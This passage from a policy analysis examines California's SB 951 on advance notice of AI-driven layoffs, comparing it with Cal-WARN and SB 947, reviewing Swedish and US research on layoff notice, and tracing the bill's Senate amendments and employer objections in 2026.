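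In March Reyes limited the notice to a "technological cessation in hiring", which meant permanently ending hiring for an occupation or position "directly and primarily" because of AI or other automation. This made the duty much easier to follow, because an employer usually knows whether it has stopped recruiting for a role, while "a reduction in hiring" could apply to any slow quarter. But it also excluded what may be the most common case, since a company that cut its intake of junior programmers from 20 a year to five would not have had to report it. The March version also added a useful requirement that employers report whether the change had created other jobs at the company, and in which occupations.

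### Penalties, lawsuits and the fund

An employer that failed to notify its workers would have owed each of them back pay and lost benefits. The formula followed Cal-WARN's and kept its maximum of 60 days, although the bill required 90 days' notice. An employer that gave 30 days' notice would therefore have owed the same back pay as one that gave none.

The mismatch also made it cheaper to break the law than to follow it. For 25 workers who each earn $1,000 a week, wages for a 90-day notice period come to about $321,000, but the employer could owe at most about $214,000 in back pay, before benefits. An employer that dismissed the workers at once would lose 90 days of work, but the loss might be small if AI was already doing that work. The bill also included a civil penalty on the same terms as Cal-WARN's.

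Both sanctions were for failing to notify workers. The bill set no back pay or fine for failing to send a hiring disruption notice, and the Labor Commissioner could issue citations only for violations involving the displacement notice. The state would therefore have depended largely on employers' voluntary compliance for its data on hiring.

Anyone could report a suspected violation of either duty to the commissioner, but they had to supply documents such as executives' public statements, shareholder reports or filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission. Dorsey's post on X would have been enough to start an inquiry if Block had not mentioned AI in its notices. This was a sensible way to check employers' explanations, because companies have reasons to tell investors about savings from AI. It would not have worked against a company that said nothing publicly about AI, and other companies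 might have learned to stay silent too.

The bill would also have let workers, their representatives and local governments sue, as Cal-WARN does. Civil penalties would have gone into a new Technological Displacement Act Fund. Once the Legislature appropriated the money, the commissioner could have spent it on enforcement, but not on retraining or payments to workers. The fund might not have collected much, since employers could avoid the penalty by paying promptly.

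EDD would have compiled the notices into a quarterly report for the Legislature's labor and budget committees, with a link to a public database of individual notices.

### The bill and Cal-WARN compared

| Duty | Cal-WARN in early 2026 | SB 951 on February 2 | Changes on March 26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must give notice | Facilities with 75 or more employees | Employers of any size, public or private | Public universities and community colleges named |
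| Trigger | 50 layoffs at one facility in 30 days, a closing, or a move of 100 miles or more | 25 workers or 25% of the workforce, counted over 12 months | Cuts in hours and ended contracts removed |
| Cause of the job losses | Any lack of work or funds | AI or automation, in whole or in substantial part | In whole or primarily |
| Length of notice | 60 days | 90 days | None |
| Independent contractors | Not covered | Covered after six months | None |
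| Details of the technology | None | System, vendor, job functions, justification | Retraining added |
| First bid on other jobs | None | Employers with more than 100 workers | None |
| Ban on discharge after notice | None | Employers with more than 100 workers | None |
| Notice about hiring | None | When AI or automation reduces or ends hiring | Only when it ends hiring permanently |
| Back pay | Up to 60 days | Up to 60 days | None |

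A large AI layoff could have triggered both laws at once, requiring notices with different deadlines and contents. The March text let employers combine the notices in one document. The Senate labor committee's staff found three leftover references to contract terminations in that text, along with a duplicated paragraph and a penalty clause that cited the wrong section. CalMatters reproduces the staff's analysis.

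### SB 947 and the veto of SB 7

The day Reyes introduced SB 951, Senator Jerry McNerney introduced a companion bill, SB 947, with the same sponsor and with Reyes as co-author. While SB 951 dealt with software that takes over workers' jobs, SB 947 would have barred employers from relying solely on automated systems to fire or discipline workers, according to the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney's *McNerney Introduces No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* (2026). A human would have had to verify such decisions independently, and employers would have had to tell workers when they had used a system to make them. The bill would also have banned systems that use workers' personal information to predict their behavior.

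McNerney's earlier notice bill, SB 7, passed both houses in 2025, but Newsom vetoed it on October 13. It would have required employers to notify workers and job applicants before using an automated system to make employment decisions. In his veto message, quoted in National Law Review's *California Governor Vetoes Bill That Would Have Required Employers to Provide Notice* (2025), Newsom objected to "unfocused notification requirements on any business using even the most innocuous tools". He also first wanted to see how well the state's new regulations on automated decisions worked.

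SB 947 therefore dropped the advance notice and required notice only after the employer had used the system. Newsom signed it on September 30, 2026, the same day as SB 951, and its duties begin on July 1, 2027, according to CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026). Before he signed it, the Legislature had also removed workers' right to sue under it, leaving enforcement to the Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors.

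Newsom's veto of SB 7 was a warning for only part of SB 951. He could hardly call the displacement notice unfocused, because it applied when people were about to lose their jobs. The February version of the hiring disruption notice was much closer to what he had rejected, since it would have applied to any employer that hired somewhat less because of any automation.

### The case for the bill

Reyes said the bill was needed to give workers time and the state data. In a statement to the Senate labor committee, Reyes argued that AI, unlike earlier technologies, can "automate entire occupations almost overnight". Without reliable figures, the government could respond only after people had lost their livelihoods.

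The federation made a similar argument, writing that earlier automation mostly affected factories, while employers were now using AI in many industries at once. Workers who lost their jobs might therefore be unemployed for a long time, and notice would give them time to retrain. The federation said this argument did not depend on AI working well, because employers were adopting the tools even where their abilities were exaggerated, and the remaining staff had to work harder when the tools failed.

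Some of the federation's evidence was weaker than it sounded. It cited an analysis by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, in which 43 percent of usage was to automate tasks. It also cited an OpenAI study of 44 occupations, and concluded from it that AI could complete many of their tasks 100 times faster and more cheaply than people. Both are about tasks, and most jobs consist of many tasks, some of which AI may not be able to do. The federation also listed Amazon among the companies that had announced AI-related job cuts in 2025, although Amazon's chief executive had said that its October cuts were not really driven by AI. The Amazon example does support the federation's second argument, since a notice would at least have put the company's answer on record.

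The two aims were harder to combine than Reyes and the federation acknowledged. Under the bill, a company with 200 employees that attributed 30 layoffs to AI would have to give 90 days' notice, name its vendor, offer the workers first bid on other jobs, and keep them employed for the whole notice period. It would have none of these obligations if it attributed the layoffs to a reorganization, because 30 layoffs are too few to trigger Cal-WARN. Stronger protections for displaced workers therefore gave employers more reason not to report AI as the cause, which was likely to make the state's data less reliable.

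That drawback might still have been justified if the extra time helped workers enough. The committee's staff wrote that advance notice "has proved effective" in giving employees time to adjust, but cited no supporting research.

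## What advance notice does for laid-off workers

The staff of the Senate Committee on Labor, Public Employment and Retirement (2026) were partly right that notice "has proved effective". The best evidence is from Sweden, where a longer notice period helped older office workers move to new jobs with less time out of work and smaller pay cuts. In the United States the benefits look smaller and less certain. American researchers have mostly compared workers who had at least a month's notice with workers who had less, which leaves open whether 90 days is better than 60.

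### Searching for work before the layoff

A worker who learns of a layoff two months ahead can look for another job while still earning a wage, and one who finds a job in time avoids unemployment. The employer bears most of the burden, because people who know they are losing their jobs may work less hard, take time off for interviews, or leave before the employer is ready.

*Mandatory notice and layoff, job search, and efficiency* (Cederlöf, Fredriksson and colleagues, 2024) describes this trade-off with a simple model. An employer learns privately that a job will soon stop being worth its wage. If it tells the worker, it loses αy, a share α of the worker's output y. The worker gains σ, the increase in expected income from starting to look for work early. The employer gets none of that gain, so without a law it doesn't give notice, even when the worker's gain σ would be larger than its own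 loss αy.

Under a notice law, an employer can either give notice and accept the loss, αy, or pay the worker about σ to leave without notice. Paying is cheaper whenever σ is smaller than αy, so the law tends to produce notice where notice is worth more than it costs. The drawback is that an employer can also limit its losses by postponing the layoff and keeping someone in a job that no longer justifies the wage.

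### Why comparing workers with and without notice misleads

In a US survey of displaced workers, 85 percent of those with at least 30 days' written notice spent some time out of work, compared with 89 percent of the rest, according to *A Word of WARN-ing* (Malik and Rabier, 2025). Notice may not explain this gap, because the workers who get it are different to begin with. In states with their own notice laws, they had held their jobs for an average of 6.8 years and earned $1,026 a week, compared with 5.5 years and $886 for all displaced workers in those states.

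Employers' choices about whom to warn could bias estimates of how much notice helps. The estimates would be too high if employers mainly warn valued staff who would have found work quickly anyway, and too low if they mainly warn people they expect to struggle. *Advance Notice, Job Search, and Postdisplacement Earnings* (Ruhm 1994) found that early warnings went disproportionately to workers who could expect relatively low wages in their next job. But *Advance Notice and Postdisplacement Joblessness* (Ruhm 1992) tried to correct for employers' choices, and the results suggested that earlier research had substantially overstated the benefit.

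A more convincing test needs something that changes how much notice people get without changing who they are. In Sweden, a birthday does this.

### The Swedish evidence

Swedish law requires one to six months' notice, depending on how long a person has worked for the employer. Many collective agreements for private-sector office workers add another six months for people over 55 with ten years' service. Cederlöf and colleagues used the national register of layoffs from 2005 to 2016 to compare workers laid off between 52 and 55 with those laid off between 55 and 58. Workers just under and just over 55 should otherwise have similar prospects, so a sudden jump in outcomes at that age is probably due to the notice rule. The two groups had also earned about the same in the four years before their layoffs.

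At the age-55 threshold, actual notice rose by about 2.6 months, from 6.7 months. Workers just over 55 stayed with their old employer 1.3 months longer than those just under 55, and spent nearly 1.3 fewer months out of work over the next two years. They took no longer to find a new job, which is unusual because people who receive more generous unemployment benefits generally take longer.

Workers with longer notice also lost less pay. Workers just under 55 took a 9.3 percent wage cut when they moved to a new job, compared with 6.1 percent for those just over 55. The difference faded within two years, apparently because workers with shorter notice were more likely to change jobs again for a better one. Over the first two calendar years, the longer notice was worth about 1.6 months' pay. Less time out of work accounted for 59 percent of that, higher wages for 14 percent, and severance pay for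 27 percent.

Some employers paid workers severance to accept less notice than the rules required. Unions bargain for everyone in a layoff together, so workers under 55 got larger payments when more of the coworkers laid off with them were over 55. Cederlöf and colleagues used this variation to separate the effect of severance from that of notice. They estimated that an extra month of notice reduced time out of work by 0.6 months and raised the next job's wage by 1.7 percent. An extra month's salary in severance increased time out of work by 1.5 months and had no measurable effect on wages.

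Under Cal-WARN, an employer can in effect pay workers instead of giving them notice. The payment covers their bills, but the Swedish results suggest that it doesn't replace the chance to look for work while still employed. One reason is that searching while employed seems to work better. Using three methods, Cederlöf and colleagues estimated that the same amount of searching was 12 to 29 percent more likely to lead to a job if the person was still employed. But the harm from severance may be specific to the workers who accepted it, who were probably the ones who expected to gain least from an early search.

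The costs to employers were also substantial. Cederlöf and colleagues compared firms that had layoffs of similar size but kept their notified workers for different lengths of time. They estimated that a worker's productivity fell by about 37 percent after notice. They then estimated what society lost when employers kept people on who could have been working elsewhere, and added everything up:

| Effect of the longer notice | Months of pay per laid-off worker |
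|---|---|
| Less time out of work and higher wages | +1.16 |
| Lower productivity during notice | −0.49 |
| Delayed layoffs | −0.38 |
| Net effect on production | +0.29 |

Severance is not in the table because it only moves money from the employer to the worker. The workers clearly gained, but the net figure has a standard error of 0.35, so the true effect on production could easily be zero or slightly negative.

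It is hard to know how far these results apply to California. The workers were in their fifties, with long service, and Cederlöf and colleagues warn that such workers may gain more from notice than most. They already had more than six months' notice, three times what Cal-WARN requires, and their unions could negotiate over the terms.

### The American evidence

US researchers have relied mainly on the Displaced Worker Survey, in which the government asks people every two years about jobs they have lost. Addison's *Job changing after displacement* summarizes the first round of studies, which found that workers with notice were less likely to spend time out of work but their later wages were no higher.

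Ruhm's 1992 study found smaller benefits. Long written notice slightly raised a worker's chance of avoiding joblessness, but it did not shorten the average time without a job. This is roughly what we would expect if notice helps the workers who find a job before their last day, while everyone else still has to search while unemployed. Ruhm did find significant reductions in joblessness for women, nonwhite workers and heads of household, and in places with high unemployment.

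Ruhm's 1994 article reported a larger wage difference. Three to five years after losing their jobs, workers who had received the notice that federal law now requires were earning about 10 percent more than those who had not. Better job prospects among the notified workers do not explain the gap, because employers had tended to warn people with poorer prospects, but Ruhm could not establish that notice caused it. The gap is also hard to reconcile with the Swedish finding that the wage advantage disappeared within two years.

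Malik and Rabier tried to solve the selection problem with state laws. Seven states, including California, adopted their own notice acts between 2003 and 2019. They compared displaced workers in those states, before and after the laws took effect, with displaced workers in states that had no such law. Their sample covered 17,086 people who lost jobs between 1993 and 2019. The laws raised the share of workers who received at least 30 days' written notice by about 4 percentage points.

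The laws had only a small effect on notice, which makes it hard to measure how notice affected anything else. The standard method divides the laws' effect on joblessness by their effect on notice, and dividing one small, noisy number by another can give absurd results. Here it implied that long notice reduced joblessness by 72 to 79 percentage points, which Malik and Rabier rightly rejected as implausible. They then used a second method, which gives more weight to workers whose notice probably depended on the law. With it, they estimated that long notice reduced the chance of any jobless spell by 5.3 percentage points and the chance of one lasting more than a week by 6.0 points. Their estimates of the effects on weeks of unemployment and later earnings were too imprecise to be useful.

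The second set of figures is believable, but close to the 4.8 and 4.9 points Malik and Rabier got by just comparing workers with similar jobs, pay and tenure. Employers' choices about whom to warn may not distort the comparison much, or the second method, which relies on the same weak effect of the state laws, may not have removed the distortion.

The gains were larger for nonunion workers (6.8 points) and for workers with no education beyond high school (9.2 points), although Malik and Rabier advise caution about the second figure. Addison and Portugal found in 1992 that written notice mainly helped white-collar workers. Malik and Rabier suggest that when employers can choose, they give notice to people who are already better off, and that a binding law extends it to others. If so, a legal requirement may do more good than the older studies of voluntary notice suggest.

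In the raw survey figures, 78 percent of the workers who had at least 30 days' notice still spent more than a week without a job.

### How many workers get notice

A notice law can help only workers whose employers follow it. Before the federal act, about a third of establishments gave no notice, according to *Plant Closings* by the General Accounting Office (GAO). GAO reviewed the act twice after it took effect.

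In *Dislocated Workers*, Morra (1993) presented the first review to a Senate subcommittee. It covered 11 states in 1990, not including California. The act exempted 64 percent of the 650 layoffs that affected at least 50 people at facilities with 100 or more workers, mostly because they cut less than a third of the workforce. Closures were less likely to be exempt, but employers filed no notice for 54 percent of the 149 closures that seemed to require one. In a separate national sample of notices, 29 percent gave workers less than the required 60 days.

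The second review, GAO's *The Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification Act* (2003), found notices for only about a third of the layoffs and closings that seemed to require them. It estimated that in 2001 the federal act covered 82 percent of plant closures but only 13 percent of mass layoffs. The act excluded layoffs affecting some 415,000 people because they involved less than a third of the workforce. Employers complied more often for closures (46 percent) than for mass layoffs (26 percent). About two-thirds of the notices arrived at least 60 days ahead, and 7 percent arrived after the layoff or closure had happened.

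California has probably done better on coverage, since Cal-WARN has no one-third rule. It may also do better on compliance now that the Labor Commissioner can enforce the law, but neither review measured compliance with state acts.

Some of the employers that gave no notice paid their workers instead, or had them sign away their right to notice, sometimes in exchange for severance. Employer representatives told GAO that companies feared early departures and sabotage. Those fears seem exaggerated. GAO interviewed 23 employers that had given notice. Seventeen said that some workers resigned early, but only two said this caused hardship, and two reported sabotage. In the earlier review's survey of 251 employers, 29 percent said productivity fell after they gave notice, and 47 percent believed their workers found new jobs sooner because of the notice. But all of these employers had chosen to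 give notice, so the results may leave out those with the most to fear.

Researchers also disagreed about whether the federal act had increased notice. Addison and Blackburn concluded in 1994 that it had done little, because the share of displaced workers who reported long written notice did not rise between 1989 and 1991. The Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland's *Advance Layoff Notice Provision and the WARN Act* (2024) used data from the same survey through 2022 and reached the opposite conclusion. The share rose from about 9 percent in 1990–1991 to about 20 percent in 1992–1993, in all parts of the country, and stayed there. Many employers had at first been unaware of the law or unsure what it required, and workers had filed few lawsuits. A new notice law can therefore appear to fail in its first few years and still increase notice later. But even after employers had learned the rules, about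 four out of five displaced workers got no long written notice.

The Cleveland Fed found no clear increase in notice after three large states passed laws covering more layoffs, which seems to contradict Malik and Rabier. The results may differ mostly because the Cleveland Fed looked at each state separately, with wide margins of error, and could easily have missed a rise of 4 points.

Its result for New York is much clearer. In February 2009 the state raised its required notice from 60 days to 90, and the median length of the notices that employers filed rose from about 60 days to about 90, where it has stayed. The median did not rise in Illinois, which kept its 60-day requirement. So when a state requires 90 days' notice, employers who file notices generally give it. The figures do not show whether the longer requirement led other employers to stop filing, or whether New York's workers found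 jobs any faster.

### Layoff notices as an early signal

Notices also help people who forecast unemployment. For *Advance layoff notices and aggregate job loss*, Krolikowski and Lunsford (2024) collected WARN notices from the states and counted the workers affected each month. Changes in the count came before changes in each state's new unemployment claims, unemployment rate and private employment. An earlier version, *Advance Layoff Notices and Labor Market Forecasting* (Krolikowski and Lunsford, 2020), found the strongest effects one and two months ahead, roughly as one would expect from a 60-day notice period.

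The Cleveland Fed's researchers regularly update the count, which reached 39,006 workers in October 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Notices of Impending Layoffs by US Companies Surged in October* (2025). In monthly data going back to 2006, it had been higher only in 2008, 2009, 2020 and May 2025. Challenger's count for October was almost four times as high, but it also includes longer-term plans and layoffs too small to require notice.

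WARN notices cover only about 1.5 percent of private-sector layoffs and discharges, according to *Advance Layoff Notices and Worker Outcomes* (Fallick, Foote and colleagues, 2024). They still indicate the trend in layoffs overall because large layoffs tend to rise and fall with the rest. Counting AI layoffs is harder because nobody yet knows how the AI layoffs in the notices relate to smaller ones that the notices don't cover. A rise in notices that cite AI would be informative, but their total number would not be.

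The notices also describe plans, which can change. Fallick and colleagues matched notices from five states with employment records and found, in preliminary results, that many of the announced cuts did not appear in the records over the following six months. This lends some support to the California Chamber of Commerce's objection that AB 1356 would lead employers to warn too many people. But the states studied required 60 days' notice, so the results don't show that requiring 90 days would increase unnecessary warnings.

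### From 60 days to 90

The extra 30 days of notice in Reyes's bill, which the Senate later removed, would probably have helped some workers. If the Swedish estimates held in California, someone who earns $1,000 a week would spend about 0.6 months less out of work, worth roughly $2,600 in wages, and would earn about $17 a week more in the next job, at least for a while. In Sweden, workers stayed with their old employer for about half of any extra notice. At that rate, lower productivity would cost the employer around $800 per worker.

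Both numbers could be quite wrong. An extra month of notice could be more valuable to Californians, because more of them would still be looking for work after two months' notice than Swedes would be after nearly seven. But most of the Californians would also be younger than the Swedish workers and might have found jobs quickly without the extra month.

The employer's cost could also be higher when AI causes the layoff. The Swedish estimate assumes that a worker on notice still produces about two-thirds of what they did before. If software already does the job, the employer gets almost nothing for the extra wages, and the cost rises from $800 to about $2,200. But a company usually plans for months before it replaces a department with AI, unlike an employer that suddenly loses its largest customer. It could give notice while it is still testing the system and still needs the staff, and the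 longer notice period would then cost it much less.

The benefit is most doubtful for people whose occupation is shrinking everywhere. Notice helps by giving people a head start in looking for a job, and the best job for most people is one that uses the skills they already have. In the Swedish data, workers with longer notice seemed less likely to change occupation or industry, although Cederlöf and colleagues had too few cases to be sure. A customer service agent may not be able to stay in the same line of work if call centers across the state are adopting the same software. If a hundred laid-off agents apply for the same ten openings, earlier notice might change which of them get hired, but it won't increase the number of openings.

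Ruhm's finding that notice reduced joblessness in areas of high unemployment is mildly encouraging, because it suggests that a head start can help even when jobs are scarce. But a person whose occupation is disappearing has to learn to do something else, rather than look for the same kind of work elsewhere as a person in a depressed town can. The federation argued for the bill on the grounds that notice would give workers time to retrain, but workers on notice are usually still working full-time, and even 90 days is enough only for a short course.

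For these workers, notice may matter more because it gives state agencies time to arrange help. Morra told the subcommittee that, in past research, displaced workers were far more likely to seek help if it was available before or at the time of the layoff, and that those who got help often found jobs sooner and earned more. In 1990, more than half of the notices reached state agencies less than 60 days before the layoff, and some arrived after the workers had left. An extra month would give a workforce board more time to reach people while they are still at the work site, but the board would also need training programs to offer them, and the bill provided no money for those.

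## The Senate, April and May 2026: from 90 days to 60

SB 951 went through three Senate committees between April 8 and May 14, 2026, and Reyes agreed to amendments at each one. The last amendments cut the notice period from 90 days to 60 and limited the notice requirement to layoffs caused "in whole" by AI or other automation. The full Senate passed the bill in that form.

| Date | Body | For | Against |
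|---|---|---|---|
| April 8 | Labor, Public Employment and Retirement Committee | 3 | 1 |
| April 20 | Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee | 7 | 2 |
| May 14 | Appropriations Committee | 5 | 2 |
| May 20 | Full Senate | 28 | 9 |

The committee votes appear in the Senate's floor analysis, which CalMatters reproduces, and the floor vote in a later analysis by the California Legislature. Republicans cast all five committee votes against the bill.

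### The April hearings

Reyes told the labor committee that "we cannot manage what we cannot measure", according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Senate Standing Committee on Labor, Public Employment and Retirement* (2026). Sara Flocks of the California Federation of Labor Unions said that the federal and state notice laws responded to the deindustrialization of the 1980s and 1990s and now needed adjusting for AI. Samantha Gordon of TechEquity, an advocacy group, cited a Quinnipiac poll in which 70 percent of Americans thought AI would reduce the number of jobs, up from 56 percent a year earlier. The poll measures worry, not job losses. Gordon also said that the state lacked the data to prepare its safety net and job programs.

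Two witnesses spoke against the bill: Andrea Lynch of the California Chamber of Commerce and Chris Micheli of the Civil Justice Association of California, which lobbies to limit lawsuits against businesses. Senator María Elena Durazo said their opposition disappointed her because the bill asked for such basic information. She hoped someone in the technology industry would propose specific terms the industry could accept.

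Twelve days later, the privacy committee's staff noted that checking the data and overseeing the process "remain a concern". The bill gave EDD no way to verify what employers reported, although the Labor Commissioner could examine their books. The committee's only amendment was a minor one that removed mayors and other chief local officials from the recipients of the hiring disruption notice, the separate report that employers would file when AI led them to stop hiring for a position. The change appears in the April 22 text, which CalMatters reproduces.

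### What employers objected to

The Chamber belonged to a large coalition of employer groups, including grocers, bankers, farmers and manufacturers. The labor committee's staff summarized the coalition's arguments in the analysis for April 8, which CalMatters reproduces.

The coalition argued that the bill would regulate routine software, such as payroll automation, workflow platforms and data analytics. These were not very good examples, because since March the bill had covered only technology that replaced or automated positions, not a payroll program that just helps the payroll staff. But the coalition also noticed that an employer could owe notice for eliminating 25 positions even if it moved everyone in them to other jobs. Reyes fixed this on May 14 by limiting the definition to eliminated positions "resulting in layoffs".

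Employers also feared that the notices would expose trade secrets. EDD would post the notices online, where competitors could see which AI systems and vendors an employer used. Reyes's May amendments were meant to limit this disclosure but did little. An employer could now describe the "specific category or type" of system instead of the system itself, but it still had to name the company that developed, sold or leased it. A law firm that reported "document review software" and the name of a vendor with one product would have revealed as much as before. The amendments even added the vendor's name to the hiring disruption notice.

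The coalition later made a better argument, against requiring employers to justify their use of AI. Cal-WARN doesn't make an employer disclose its finances or projections when it blames a layoff on the economy, so it seemed odd to require more from one that blamed AI. Supporters could answer that the state already has plenty of economic data and very little about AI, but the state would learn much more from asking which jobs AI replaced than from asking why a company bought it.

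The employers' clearest success was on misconduct. The committee's staff agreed that the ban on discharging workers during the notice period made no exception for misconduct, and Reyes accepted an amendment allowing discharge for "reasonable and substantiated cause". Senator Lola Smallwood-Cuevas, who chaired the committee, said the change struck a balance and was consistent with existing law. The same amendment extended the ban to employers of every size; it had previously applied only to those with more than 100 workers. Most private employers in California can ordinarily dismiss people without giving a reason, but under the amendment small businesses would also need such cause to discharge workers during the notice period.

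Reyes made fewer changes to the right of first bid, which gave displaced workers at larger employers a claim to other jobs there. The coalition called it vague and said it would turn a notice law into a rehiring mandate, making it harder to hire people with the specialized skills that new technology requires. At the hearing, Reyes described it as a right of "first consideration", which suggests that employers could still have chosen someone else. But Reyes never added that to the bill or filled the provision's other gaps. The May amendments only made the right yield to any conflicting union contract, which didn't help employers without one.

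Finally, the coalition wanted the bill to match Cal-WARN, since a large AI layoff could trigger both. It asked for 60 days' notice, a minimum of 75 employees, notice contents closer to Cal-WARN's, and no coverage of independent contractors. The staff thought it made sense to cover all employers, since businesses of any size can use AI, but asked whether small ones had the personnel staff to comply. By the time the bill left the Senate, the coalition had won the 60-day notice period and some of the changes to the notice's contents. The bill still covered contractors and did not include the 75-employee minimum.

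Employers also worried about lawsuits and complaints. The coalition objected to letting "third or uninterested parties" report employers to the Labor Commissioner, and predicted that any speculative news story about a company's technology would set off complaints. That prediction seems overstated, because a complainant had to supply documents before the commissioner would consider the report. But Smallwood-Cuevas also said some of these third parties were bad actors, and asked Reyes to keep working on the provision, which the Senate passed unchanged.

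### Schools and local governments

Cal-WARN had never applied to public employers, and many already had their own detailed layoff rules, often written into state law or union contracts. Groups including the California State Association of Counties and the Association of California School Administrators therefore asked Reyes to exempt local governments and schools altogether.

School districts already follow a calendar built around March 15 layoff notices for both "certificated" employees, such as teachers, and "classified" employees, such as clerks and bus drivers. Under SB 951, a district replacing clerks with software would also have had to give notice on a second schedule.

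The rehire lists were a harder problem. School employees who lose their jobs to budget cuts or reduced services have 39 months to return to the same classification without losing seniority, and the most senior gets the first offer. Suppose a district laid off a clerk in a budget cut in 2025 and replaced a more junior clerk with software in 2027. If a clerical job then opened, the first clerk would be ahead on the rehire list, but the second would have the right of first bid. The bill didn't specify which clerk should get the job.

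Local governments also expected the bill to overlap or conflict with the agreements they often negotiate with unions over workplace technology. They argued that, because the bill covered independent contractors, a city could owe back pay to a private company's employees. That doesn't follow from the coverage of independent contractors alone, since a contracting firm's employees are not usually independent contractors. But the bill's broad definition of an employer could have included a city that closely supervised a contractor's staff.

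On May 14 Reyes changed the definition of an employer to exclude school districts that already give layoff notices under the Education Code. These districts would instead report technological displacements and hiring cessations to EDD once a year. This was a sensible compromise, since their employees already got notice and the state would still get its data. The Senate did not extend the same treatment to community college districts, cities or counties.

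The new exception for union contracts didn't satisfy the counties either. They argued that it would leave employers, unions and eventually courts to work out when a contract conflicted with the right of first bid. The exception also did nothing about civil service rules, which require competitive examinations and reemployment lists whether or not a union contract mentions them. In August, the Rural County Representatives of California still opposed the bill unless the Legislature removed public agencies from it, according to its *Bill of the Week* (2026).

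### The $823.7 million in settlements

The coalition cited a study of California employers to show what litigation might cost. According to the staff's summary, businesses paid about $823.7 million in settlements in fiscal year 2022–23 "in matters where WARN notices and PAGA claims overlapped". That figure is not the cost of lawsuits over layoff notices, although the wording makes it sound that way.

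PAGA, the Private Attorneys General Act of 2004, lets employees sue current or former employers on behalf of themselves and their coworkers for civil penalties that previously only the state could recover, according to California Workplace Law Blog's *Explaining California's Private Attorneys General Act* (2025). An employee must first file a notice with the California Labor and Workforce Development Agency (2026), which oversees both EDD and the Labor Commissioner's parent department. The act applies to almost any Labor Code violation, and penalties can add up across employees and pay periods. The most common claims concern unpaid overtime, missed breaks, inaccurate wage statements, late final pay and unreimbursed expenses, according to the law firm Nixon Peabody's *PAGA in California* (2026).

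The coalition had some reason to bring up PAGA, because SB 951 would have added new duties to the Labor Code and employees could probably have used the act to sue over them. At the April 8 hearing, Ashley Hoffman of the Chamber said of SB 947 that PAGA claims would remain possible even if the Legislature removed that bill's own right to sue.

The study is *The Impact of PAGA on Business Viability and Employment Security* (2023), by the California Business and Industrial Alliance (CABIA). CABIA matched EDD's list of employers that had filed WARN notices with the state's list of employers that had proposed PAGA settlements. In 2022–23, 569 employers filed notices and 3,165 had proposed settlements. The $823.7 million is the total of the settlements for the 136 employers on both lists. That total would include a retailer that settled a claim about meal breaks and also closed a warehouse that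 year, even if its notice of the closing fully complied with the law.

CABIA used the same match to argue that PAGA lawsuits cause layoffs. It found that 4.3 percent of employers with settlements had filed a WARN notice, compared with 0.034 percent of all other employers, which made them 126 times as likely to file. But the other employers were nearly all of California's 1.26 million, and most of those are far too small to owe a notice. Large companies file more WARN notices because the law applies only to large layoffs at sizable facilities. They also have more employees who might bring a PAGA claim. PAGA settlements and WARN notices would therefore tend to occur at the same companies even if neither affected the other.

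Suppose, hypothetically, that only 20,000 employers were large enough to owe a notice, including every employer with a settlement. Then 4.3 percent of the employers with settlements would have filed a notice, compared with about 2.6 percent of the others in that group. The ratio would fall from 126 to less than 2.

What remained could still have other explanations. A company that is running out of money may underpay its staff and then lay them off. Layoffs can also lead to claims, since late final pay is a common violation and laid-off workers have less to fear from suing. CABIA didn't report whether the lawsuits came before or after the layoffs. To support its conclusion, it would have needed to compare employers of similar size in the same industries and check whether layoffs rose after the lawsuits began.

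The study also contains an arithmetic error. For 2021–22, CABIA subtracted 71 employers from 285 and got 114 instead of 214. It reported that employers with settlements were 258 times as likely to file a notice that year, but the correct figure is about 144. In *New Study PAGA Lawsuits Linked to Layoffs*, a post promoting the research, CABIA wrote that California employers had issued 3 million WARN notices in 2022–23, but its own table lists 888.

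Even the settlement total was out of date by 2026, because the Legislature had reformed PAGA in 2024. The Chamber had welcomed the results, and CalChamber's *PAGA Reform 2024* (2025) cited reports of faster settlements and lower penalties from law firms that represent employers. The $823.7 million shows that some large employers paid a lot to settle labor claims under the old rules, but it doesn't indicate how many lawsuits SB 951 would have added or what they would have cost.

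### What the bill would cost the state

EDD told the Appropriations Committee that the bill would cost it $1.8 million once and at least $400,000 a year after that, according to the committee's May 4 analysis, reproduced by CalMatters. EDD also warned that it might not be able to change its computer systems by January 1, 2027, when the bill would take effect. By May 14, the Department of Industrial Relations had estimated that it would need more than $300,000 a year for enforcement staff.

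These are small sums for a state government, and the committee's analysts thought penalties might recover some of the money, though they couldn't say how much. EDD's figures stayed the same after the May amendments, even though the amendments should have reduced the number of notices. Either most of the cost was for building and running the system, or EDD hadn't had time to recalculate.

### The May 14 amendments

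The Appropriations Committee puts costly bills on a "suspense file" and decides on them together without taking testimony, so nobody had to explain the May amendments at a hearing. The closest thing to an explanation is a short list of Reyes's amendments in the committee's revised analysis, reproduced by CalMatters. According to the list, the amendments were meant to align the timelines with Cal-WARN and to remove the 25 percent trigger because it "captures small businesses".

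Both reasons match what employers had asked for. At the April hearing, Lynch had complained that the bill's notice period and trigger differed from Cal-WARN's. Flocks had told the committee that the federation was willing to keep working with the opposition. Reyes and the federation probably gave up the extra month to get the bill through, although neither said so at the hearing.

| Provision | March 26 text | Text the Senate passed | Changed |
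|---|---|---|---|
| Length of notice | 90 days | 60 days | May 14 |
| Trigger | 25 workers or 25% of the workforce | 25 workers within 30 days | May 14 |
| AI or automation as the cause | "In whole or primarily" | "In whole" | May 14 |
| Ban on discharge | Employers with more than 100 workers, no exceptions | All employers, with an exception for cause | April 9 |
| Right of first bid | Employers with more than 100 workers | Same, unless it conflicts with a union contract | May 14 |
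| Who receives the hiring notice | EDD, workforce board, chief local officials | EDD | April 22 and May 14 |
| School districts | Covered | Annual report to EDD if they already give layoff notices | May 14 |

Under the new trigger, an employer with fewer than 25 workers would never have to give a displacement notice. It would still have to send EDD a hiring disruption notice if AI led it to permanently stop hiring for a position, because that requirement applied to employers of any size.

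The 30-day window also made it much easier to keep gradual layoffs below the notice threshold. A company that replaced three support workers a month would no longer have reached it, and a large company could have cut 24 jobs every 31 days, or 288 in a year, without giving notice. Employers could already avoid Cal-WARN notices in the same way.

Cutting the notice period to 60 days did fix one flaw in the bill. Back pay was capped at 60 days, so under the 90-day version, breaking the law would have cost an employer less than following it.

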